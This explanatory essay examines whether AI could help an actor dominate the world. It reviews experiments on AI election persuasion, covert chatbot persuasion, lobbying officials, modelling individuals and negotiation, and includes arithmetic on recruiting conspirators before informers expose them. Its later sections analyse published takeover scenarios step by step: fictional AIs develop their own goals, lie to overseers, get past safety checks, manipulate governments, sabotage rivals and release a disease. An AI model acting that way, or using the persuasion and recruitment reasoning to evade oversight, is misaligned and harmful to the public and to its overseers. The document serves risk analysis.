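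The errors probably didn't make the model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones.

In the 2026 contest, people's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation. A dishonest campaign might therefore be harmed very little by its inaccuracy until a journalist or an opponent exposed the false claims.

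### Petitions, donations and fading effects

A campaign needs people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

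The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the petition, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it. AI might therefore be useful for getting a candidate's supporters to vote, but each additional supporter who votes adds only one vote to the candidate's lead, while a voter who switches from the rival candidate adds two.

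AI could also raise money. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. But signing a petition or giving away a few pence takes less effort than voting, and none of these experiments measured votes.

The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in opinion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up five to ten months after the 2026 contest, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before the election or talk to them repeatedly.

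### Getting voters to listen

Real campaigns have had much less success than these experiments suggest. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments in the United States with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Mother Jones explains that advertising a few months before an election seemed to work, but the effect had worn off by election day.

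Some voters can be persuadable even when a campaign's average effect is zero. Kalla and Broockman describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out whom it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to canvass gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polling and intuition would have. An AI could run many more such experiments and correct its campaign as the results came in.

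Shifting mass opinion first requires getting people's attention, which researchers can pay for. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. In an election with 150 million voters, a shift of one percentage point means 1.5 million people changing sides. If these costs applied to votes and did not rise with scale, the shift would cost $72 million to $111 million, which a large trading firm could easily afford. But the experiments behind the estimate measured opinions on policies, and Chen and colleagues thought ordinary methods were much easier to expand.

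A company that owned a popular chatbot would already have an audience it could try to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this might work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Some of the other participants used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

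The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

Lack of opportunity was part of the problem. Four in ten users of the persuasive version never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. People whose conversations offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages, but they were no more persuaded. A brief remark in a conversation about something else may just not be very persuasive.

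A company could push harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained approach, users were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. A chatbot also has few natural openings to discuss elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

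### Tailoring the message

Political consultants have long hoped to use personal data to persuade each voter with a different message. In a 2023 test described by MIT News in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, Tappin and colleagues showed many advertisements to more than 23,000 people, then used the results to choose advertisements for another 5,000. Advertisements chosen to suit one characteristic, such as the viewer's party, could be 70 per cent more effective than the best general advertisement shown to everyone. Using up to four characteristics brought no further benefit, and the advantage varied a lot between issues.

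AI has not made tailoring messages to individuals much more useful. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote for particular people moved opinion by 4.8 points, while its general messages moved it by 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring. In the 2025 British experiments, which included models trained on personal data, tailoring added an average of 0.43 points.

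*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* is more favourable to tailoring, estimating that matching advertisements to personality would persuade about 2,500 more people per 100,000. But this estimate is based on people's ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, and Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings rarely correlate with actual changes of opinion.

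Personal tailoring therefore seems to add little to a good general message, so anyone trying to shift average opinion mostly doesn't need detailed predictions about individuals. An AI that had talked privately with someone for years might know enough to tailor messages more effectively, but none of these experiments tested that.

### What one percentage point is worth

A small shift can be very valuable in a close election. Suppose two candidates each expect 50 per cent of the vote, and the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If one candidate gains s points, that candidate's chance of winning is

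Φ(s/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. A one-point shift raises the chance of winning from 50 to 69 per cent, and a three-point shift raises it to 93 per cent. The table also shows what the same shifts are worth to candidates who start behind.

| Expected vote share | Chance of winning with no shift | With a 1-point shift | With a 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
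| 50% | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| 48% | 16% | 31% | 69% |
| 45% | 1% | 2% | 16% |

The hidden campaign that Velez and colleagues tested might therefore matter in an even race, despite its small effect. If a third of voters used the chatbot and it shifted their votes by one point, the total vote would shift by a third of a point and the chance of winning would rise to 57 per cent. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people have firmer opinions.

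An actor could get more reliable results by influencing many races at once. Suppose a party needs to win at least 21 of 40 evenly matched districts to control a legislature. If the forecast errors are independent, a one-point shift towards the party in every district raises its chance of control from 44 to about 99 per cent. But the errors usually have common causes, such as a recession or an unpopular leader. If all the districts moved together, the same shift would raise the chance only from 50 to 69 per cent, as in a single race.

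Opponents can use AI too, which would offset some of the gain. If one campaign gains three points by using AI and its rival wins back two the same way, the net shift is one point. Keeping persuasive AI from rivals would be hard, because special training made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An AI company could still give one side an advantage by refusing to let its best models argue for the other.

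Opponents could also warn voters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that AI is less persuasive when people know that it is meant to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions about economics if they thought it was politically biased. A campaign that could not match its rival's AI might therefore reduce the damage by attacking the AI's reputation.

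### After the election

Winning an election gives a candidate an office, but other people still have to carry out the winner's orders. Yoon Suk Yeol's election as South Korea's president did not make soldiers and legislators go along with his declaration of martial law in 2024.

Some winners get much more. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary and two-thirds of the seats in parliament. That majority was enough to write a new constitution without the other parties' support, and Orbán's government also used it to change the courts and the electoral system. Under rules like Hungary's, a few points of vote share could decide whether a government can rewrite the constitution or only pass ordinary laws.

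In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that persuasive AI is a minor danger compared with elected leaders who already override courts and other checks on their power. But if Simon is right about those leaders, persuasive AI is more dangerous, because an actor who can choose the winner of an election gains more when the winner faces weaker checks.

Mass opinion can also affect whether those checks hold. Legislators may be reluctant to oppose a president their voters love, and soldiers may hesitate to fire on a large crowd. AI seems able to mobilise people who already agree, which could help a leader fill the streets with supporters, but it could equally help the leader's opponents. Joining a dangerous protest is also a much bigger decision than signing a petition, so AI may be less able to prompt it.

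World domination would require control over many governments. If an actor needed to win five independent, evenly matched elections, its chance of winning all five would be 3 per cent without persuasion, 16 per cent with a one-point shift in each, and 71 per cent with a three-point shift. No shift in votes would give it control of China or North Korea, which have nuclear weapons and do not hold competitive national elections. The winning candidates might also stop cooperating once in office, and the actor would then have to influence a few particular people instead of the average voter.

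### Measuring the effect on a national vote

Researchers could settle much of the uncertainty by measuring actual votes. Ballots are secret, but officials publish the totals for each precinct, or local voting area. A campaign could choose precincts at random, offer their residents conversations with a persuasive AI before an election, and compare their vote totals with those of other precincts.

This would require a large experiment. Suppose that, after allowing for past results, precincts' vote shares vary with a standard deviation of four points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point shift, researchers would need about 500 precincts and would run the AI campaign in half of them. If only a tenth of voters took part and their votes shifted by one point, the total would move by 0.1 points, and detecting that would take about 50,000 precincts. The experiment should also include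 races in which both sides use AI, since a shift that disappears when the opponent responds would do little to help anyone seeking dominance.

AI companies could provide useful evidence sooner by publishing how many voters discuss an election with their chatbots in the weeks before it. If 5 per cent did, and each conversation was as persuasive as the open conversations about basic income, the total would shift by about one point. The real effect would probably be much smaller, because people hold firmer opinions about candidates and the users most interested in politics are usually the hardest to persuade.

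## Persuading and bargaining with key decision-makers

An actor could try to win over the few people who already hold power instead of shifting millions of voters by a point or two. This is worth doing only if those people's decisions matter. A president who refuses to sign a treaty may only delay it if the next president faces the same pressures and signs.

### Leaders who survived and leaders who did not

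A leader's effect on a country is hard to measure, because countries often change leaders when they are changing in other ways too. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, got around this by comparing assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had forced him to travel by train instead of by plane. If luck like this decides which attempts succeed, later differences between the two groups of countries are probably effects of the deaths.

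Jones and Olken found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They mainly used the 251 in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. Before the attempts, the countries whose leaders died had similar levels of democracy, war and energy use to the countries whose leaders survived, though their populations differed.

An autocrat's assassination raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 13 percentage points, compared with a failed attempt. The effect was still present after ten years but much weaker after twenty. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no measurable effect on institutions. The results for war were less clear. Assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts and perhaps shorten large ones, but they made no difference to whether new wars began.

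An autocrat can therefore be a particular that changes the outcome, although most autocracies stayed autocracies whether or not the leader died. Democratic leaders may matter in ways this method misses, since a president can change chip export policy without changing the constitution. The study also suggests that killing leaders is a poor way to control a country's direction. About three-quarters of attempts failed, and failed attempts seemed to push institutions slightly in the opposite direction from successful ones, so the average effect of an attempt was small. An actor that persuaded a leader instead could choose how the country's policy changed.

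### What moves mayors and legislators

Officials do sometimes act on what they hear. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute talk on evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent attended. Attending raised a municipality's chance of using the letters 15 to 24 months later by ten percentage points, from 32 per cent.

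That is about 33 extra municipalities for 881 invitations. The request was easy to accept because the letters are cheap and bring in money, and because an association of the mayors' own municipalities was hosting the event. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed officials the results of research on programmes for young children. About a quarter did not change their estimates of the programmes' effects.

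American state legislators were more wary of lobbyists. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three real lobbyists and found no significant effect in any of them. In one, a disabled veteran briefed legislators in person about bills to help veterans. They co-sponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he was assigned to explain, compared with 16.3 per cent of bills in the control group. They co-sponsored 26.7 per cent when a member of the legislature's staff provided the same information. Adjusting for differences between the bills cut the staffer's advantage by more than half, to about four percentage points.

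The other three experiments were weaker tests. Lobbyists for colleges contacted about 200 legislators, mostly by email, and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. Fewer than 4 per cent did so, whether or not they received a research summary.

The contrast between the veteran and the staffer suggests that an AI might have more influence as a legislator's research assistant than as a lobbyist, because a legislator who relied on it to summarise every bill might trust it as they would a staffer. But the staffer briefed legislators openly on particular bills, and a chatbot's covert attempts at persuasion hardly moved ordinary users.

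Experiments on the public would help predict how officials respond to persuasion if both groups respond in the same way. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review compared 162 experimental effects on political elites and ordinary people, and found a statistically significant difference in only 19. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result but doubted how much it proves, because two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. Of the 139 effects they considered relevant, only 28 were significant among the public and 30 among elites. Of the 30 that were significant among elites, 19 differed from the effect on the public, though choosing cases where elites reacted strongly probably exaggerates the gap.

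Later work by Bram supports Kertzer. In five experiments, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. This matters more to a plotter, because one who offered to help a politician entrench their party might not have to change the politician's mind about anything.

### How well AI can model one person

An actor choosing what to offer a particular minister would like a model that predicts how that minister will respond. The best test of such models so far involves ordinary Americans. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 people for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In the latest version of the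 study, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict answers and choices it had not seen.

People are not perfectly consistent, so Park and colleagues repeated the questions two weeks later. The table shows how often each method matched a person's original survey answers and how far, on a scale from 0 to 1, it was from their choices in the games.

| Method | Survey answers matched | Average error in money games |
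|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| AI with age, sex and other basic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| AI with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller AI also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the interview-based model closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and predicting a person's answers as consistently as the person repeats them. This is a fairer measure than the widely quoted 85 per cent accuracy of earlier models, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was a percentage of people's own consistency. By that earlier measure, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent in the latest data.

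With only a random fifth of each interview, the model's accuracy fell just from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent (without the other survey answers). Most senior politicians have said far more in public than a fifth of an interview contains, although they are more guarded than someone telling an interviewer their life story.

The results from the games played for money are more worrying for a plotter. Interviewing people for two hours did not help the AI predict their choices, even though those choices were fairly stable. The specially trained model had a lower error, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player decides whether to betray a partner. That choice is closer to a conspirator's problem than a survey is. The AI also overestimated how selfishly people would behave, so a plotter who relied on it might expect too many officials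 to take a bribe.

A model could still help choose between messages. Across five psychology experiments, simulated effects were typically about five times too large, but their sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. That is encouraging for someone who only wants to know which message works best, though five experiments are very few and the effects were averages over the whole sample.

Models built from what people have written do worse. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether AI could infer personality from a person's text and found that many models gave answers close to the population average. This could keep their average error low, because most people are near the average. Such a model would be least useful for the unusual people a planner most needs to understand.

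*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used AI to predict how real politicians voted. Its weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.793, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). But members usually vote with their party group, so much of this accuracy may come from predicting how parties vote. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that, in surveys, AI predicts opinions tied to party loyalty better than personal judgements. Whether to betray a president of the same party is a personal judgement for a defence minister, so it may be harder to predict than a vote in parliament.

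### Bargaining with people and with their AI

An actor that cannot predict what an official would want in return for cooperating can try to negotiate a deal. AI could already negotiate in a game by 2022, when Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. They measured how the two sides divided the surplus, which is the value of a deal beyond what both would get by walking away. If a buyer would pay up to $500,000 for a building and the seller would accept $400,000, the surplus is $100,000. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus, which for the buyer in this example would mean paying about $440,000.

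GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the role may explain part of its advantage. In 40 negotiations over several terms of a job offer, where each side played both roles, the students took 53.8 per cent. The difference from an even split was not statistically significant. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may bargain better.

The right style of bargaining depends on how badly the actor needs a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Friendly agents reached agreement more often, but dominant agents got better terms when they did reach a deal. An actor with many possible partners can be tough, because it can move on if one refuses. It would have to be more accommodating with the one general who commands the capital's garrison.

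Officials may soon have their own AI negotiators, and the quality of those negotiators could matter. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that in two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. Sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item, about 12 per cent of the average price, and people with the weaker one did not clearly notice their disadvantage, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

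People may also bargain harder with an AI if they know it is one. In one version of the experiment in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents with the same label and 2.4 to opponents labelled as AI. An AI could avoid these lower offers by hiding that it was an AI or by hiring a human negotiator, though hiring one would add another person who might reveal what it was doing.

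No participant in these experiments had to risk prison. Skill at bargaining helps divide a surplus, but there may be no surplus if an official would not betray the government for anything the actor could offer.

### When another official will do

Persuasion is more reliable with many targets than with one. Suppose officials' support for a request, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 25, and that anyone above 50 agrees. About 21 per cent would agree without any persuasion. If a conversation raises everyone's support by 12 points, roughly the average effect of AI on the British public, 37 per cent agree. An actor that talks to 1,000 officials therefore gains about 160 supporters, while one that talks to a single official has an 84 per cent chance of not changing that official's decision.

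Targeting individuals can have some of the advantages of mass persuasion if any one of several officials could grant the request. A company that wants a site for a data centre can ask hundreds of mayors and needs only one to agree. A rough model of each mayor then becomes much more useful, because the company can use it to decide whom to ask.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 officials would agree to a request, and that an AI flags 70 per cent of the willing officials and 20 per cent of the others. It flags 250 people, of whom 70, or 28 per cent, are willing. If the actor asks ten of the flagged officials, the chance that at least one agrees is about 96 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for ten officials chosen at random. But if only one particular official can grant the request, the AI can at best raise the estimated chance that she will agree from 10 to 28 per cent, so she will probably still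 refuse.

Lobbyists know that some people have no substitute. Camp and colleagues had to leave party leaders out of one experiment because the lobbyist could not risk having them assigned to the group that received no information. An actor can sometimes wait for such a person's successor or have the person dismissed. That is much harder with an autocrat, who may rule for decades and have the power to dismiss everyone else.

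World domination would involve persuading several such decision-makers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and persuading eight of their leaders to submit would leave one who could still retaliate.

### Targets who warn each other

Substitution also fails when a refusal can expose the plan. Let a be the chance that a person agrees and d the chance that the person reports the approach, while everyone else declines and keeps quiet. If there are plenty of people to ask and their responses are independent, the chance of recruiting k supporters before anyone reports is

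[a/(a + d)]ᵏ

The formula leaves out people who quietly decline because they take up only the actor's time. The table uses an assumed agreement rate of 20 per cent.

| Chance that a person reports the approach | Need 1 supporter | Need 5 | Need 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 2% | 91% | 62% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% | 13% | 0.03% |

A lawful request for a building permit gives people nothing to report, so the actor can keep asking. A conspiracy that needs 20 commanders is in the right-hand column, and a small number of informers can greatly affect its chances. Only the ratio of a to d matters, so halving the share of people who would inform helps as much as doubling the share who would agree.

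An AI that could recognise informers in advance would therefore be extremely valuable to plotters. The results from the money games give reason to doubt that interviews and past statements would be enough to identify them. Private messages might reveal more, and an AI could test people by watching how they kept a small secret before trusting them with a large one. But loyalty in small matters may be a poor guide to loyalty in a coup, and officers also watch what other officers do when deciding which side to join.

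### Testing predictions about officials

Researchers could measure how predictable officials are by recording forecasts of named officials' decisions before the officials make them. The forecasts should focus on decisions that party or habit does not settle, such as which legislators will break with their party or which mayors will adopt a new policy. If a simple rule predicts 60 per cent of such decisions correctly and an AI predicts 70 per cent, researchers would need about 180 independent decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

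Researchers should also compare the AI's predictions with those of the official's close colleagues and of the official. If the AI did no better than colleagues even with years of the official's private messages, and its accuracy stopped improving as it received more data, that would be strong evidence of a limit on prediction. If it could reliably predict choices that surprised the officials themselves, individual decision-makers would be a much smaller obstacle to a plotter than they seem now.

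A plotter also has to know how an official will respond to a particular approach. Testing whether an AI can predict this would require an experiment like Hjort and colleagues', with a forecast for each mayor. The AI would predict which mayors would adopt the policy if invited to the talk but not otherwise. Nobody can observe the same mayor both with and without an invitation, but researchers could check whether the invitation had a larger effect on the mayors the AI picked. Researchers cannot ethically run the same kind of test with treason, so even good results would leave some doubt about how officials would respond to a plot.

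## Published takeover scenarios, step by step

Nobody can ethically test whether an AI could talk officials into treason, but several writers have described in detail how people might lose control of the world to AI. Two well-known accounts from 2025 describe an AI seizing power, and another from that year describes people gradually losing influence without any AI planning it.

### Three accounts of losing control

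Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI takes over most of its research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, which makes both countries more afraid of slowing down. By September, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of American leaders and directs a fast-growing robot economy. In 2029, Agent-5 and China's AI, which is no more loyal to people, agree to merge into a single system. That system kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending,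 the committee votes to stop using Agent-4, and people stay in control.

AI 2027's forecasters have since changed their dates more than the events they expect. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75 per cent. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings about Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's own contribution had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, five months earlier than in the scenario. They all now expect that AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers will exist in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below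 4 per cent, so the pace of AI research surprised professional forecasters even though it is an aggregate.

The Sable story is the middle part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company called Galvanic tests a new model, Sable, on hard mathematical problems overnight. Sable gets past the company's safety checks and passes its aims on to later copies, which businesses around the world install. The copies gather money, computers and human helpers, and sabotage competing AI projects. Some military laboratories remain out of reach, so Sable releases a disease that makes people depend on AI for treatment and on robots to replace the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign itself, becomes far more intelligent and uses up the Earth. Yudkowsky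 and Soares have since written in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the book's title does not express complete certainty, though they still think extinction overwhelmingly likely.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario that needs no hostile AI. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, and a loss in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in catastrophe even if no single advance in AI is transformative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people who have lost their jobs can no longer afford basic necessities. Nobody in this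 account has to gain a decisive strategic advantage, since many competing AI systems and institutions could share the power that people lose.

### What each step depends on

The table sorts the main steps of each account. A step is "replaceable" if it depends on a particular event or decision, but another attempt or a different event could lead to the same result. The classifications are judgements.

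| Account | Step | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over most AI research | Aggregate | Progress adds up over many experiments |
| | China steals a model and the race tightens | Replaceable | Close American rivals would create similar pressure |
| | Agent-4 develops its own goals | Replaceable | Later models could too, and China's AI does in both endings |
| | The committee keeps Agent-4 running | One-shot | After the opposite vote, researchers expose Agent-4 and shut it down |
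| | Agent-5 wins over the government | Replaceable | It can work around an official who resists |
| | Robots build more robots | Aggregate | One failed factory hardly changes the total |
| | The American and Chinese AIs make a deal | Replaceable | They can keep negotiating |
| | The AI attacks humanity | One-shot | A failed attack would reveal its intentions |
| Sable | Galvanic makes a technical breakthrough | Replaceable | Other advances could produce an equally dangerous AI |
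| | Sable gets past Galvanic's checks | One-shot | Galvanic could shut Sable down if it noticed |
| | Sable obtains its own computers | Replaceable | The story offers several ways to do this |
| | Sable gathers money and helpers | Aggregate | It approaches so many people that most refusals don't matter |
| | Sable holds back rival AIs | Replaceable | It can try several kinds of sabotage, though it must stop every serious rival |
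| | Sable releases a disease | One-shot | People who traced the disease to Sable could turn against it |
| | Machines replace human workers | Aggregate | The result depends on total robot production |
| | Sable redesigns itself | Replaceable | It can continue its research until it succeeds |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Companies replace workers with AI | Aggregate | A great many companies make this choice |
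| | Governments rely less on citizens | Aggregate | The change depends on totals such as tax revenue and staffing |
| | AI produces more of what people read and watch | Aggregate | No single work or publisher matters much |
| | Countries fail to agree on limits | Replaceable | They can negotiate again, so no one failure is final |

Some of the replaceable steps may be harder than they look. *AI 2027* suggests that Agent-5 could win over the government with only the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. But in Camp and colleagues' experiments, real lobbyists had no significant effect on state legislators. Agent-5's position would help it more than its skill would, because officials would consult it for hours a day and trust it as they trust their own staff.

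The AIs in *AI 2027* also put off one-shot steps for as long as they can. Agent-4 does not try to escape from OpenBrain. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that an escaped AI might get caught and would have far fewer computers than the AIs still inside the companies. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps giving advice and trading favours. By the time its successor attacks, machines already do most of the work and the fighting.

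Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before the attack, and considers the ending "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AIs with the wrong goals. On this view, the AI has its decisive strategic advantage well before it kills anyone. Lifland thinks the chance that such an AI would kill everyone is below 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

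### If the least predictable step failed

In *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two of the six had changed their minds, it would have voted 6–4 to slow down. A vote this close is very hard to forecast. If each of the ten members independently had a 60 per cent chance of voting to continue, the chance that at least six would do so is 63 per cent. If each member's chance were 50 per cent, it would be only 38 per cent. Agent-4 also has little help with the vote, because the far more persuasive Agent-5 does not exist until the following month.

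The slowdown ending shows what might happen if the vote went the other way. Once Agent-4's copies are cut off from one another, researchers catch them telling contradictory lies, shut Agent-4 down, and build safer models over the next few months. So the race ending does depend on a one-time particular, the vote. But Lifland says that people in the slowdown ending are luckier than they should expect to be. He and his co-authors tried for a while to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, is harsher and describes "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

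An AI might also survive a vote against it. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Steven Veld changes the story so that two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. In his version, an AI lets China take it so that it can escape the company.

Even if the slowdown succeeds, a few people end up with extraordinary power. The president forces OpenBrain's American competitors to sell it most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, some of whom fantasise about taking over the world, then controls what the AIs are for. The vote seems to affect whether an AI or a few people could dominate the world more than it affects whether anyone could.

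In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a sufficiently cautious company would notice the warning signs and shut Sable down immediately, so Sable could lose on its first morning. They suggest that the company might then try several other clever plans, any of which could produce another dangerous AI. This is a reasonable argument that humanity would still be in danger, but Sable would already have been shut down.

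The release of the disease also requires a lot of luck. A security monitor is distracted at the right time, neighbours play the bagpipes on a dare, and an infected researcher puts the symptoms down to stress. The outbreak then happens to kill many AI researchers who were at a conference nearby. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose a slow, comprehensible route. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence. That would avoid the disease and its coincidences, but it would make self-improvement easy, whereas in the published story Sable needs three years to learn how to improve itself without changing its goals.

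In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the hardest thing to predict is whether governments will work together to protect human influence. A single country that limited automation might only fall behind the others, leaving the outcome much the same. A worldwide agreement could change the outcome, and governments could attempt one every year until they lost the power to enforce it. Predictions based only on aggregates can also fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped for a decade, people would have much more time to adapt their laws and institutions.

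### Convenient events and many paths

Critics say both takeover stories assume too much. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the final biological attack is "far from the slam-dunk" the scenario describes. He says technology powerful enough to threaten humanity within a few years should also give people much better defences, but the scenario gives most of the benefits to one side.

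In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answers that in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make advanced AI loyal to anyone, so people have no advanced AI they can trust to defend them. This is consistent with the story, but it makes the attack's success depend on an earlier failure that is uncertain. The scenario describes the older Agent-2 as mostly aligned, so the defenders might have some trustworthy AI, though it would be much weaker than their attacker.

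In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that Yudkowsky and Soares use theory and parables where readers would expect evidence, and that they devote one of their book's three parts to a fictional AI. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the story is not the evidence, and write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case". They also list other ways the story could begin, including a decade in which AI progress stalls and a slow integration of AI into the economy, similar to the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

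Their main defence is that an ending can be much easier to predict than the path to it. The book's online *Resources for Part II* accept that a few plausible choices are enough to make any one path very unlikely, but say that "many paths lead to the same destination". Lifland similarly regards the details of *AI 2027* as an existence proof, one example of how events could plausibly fit together.

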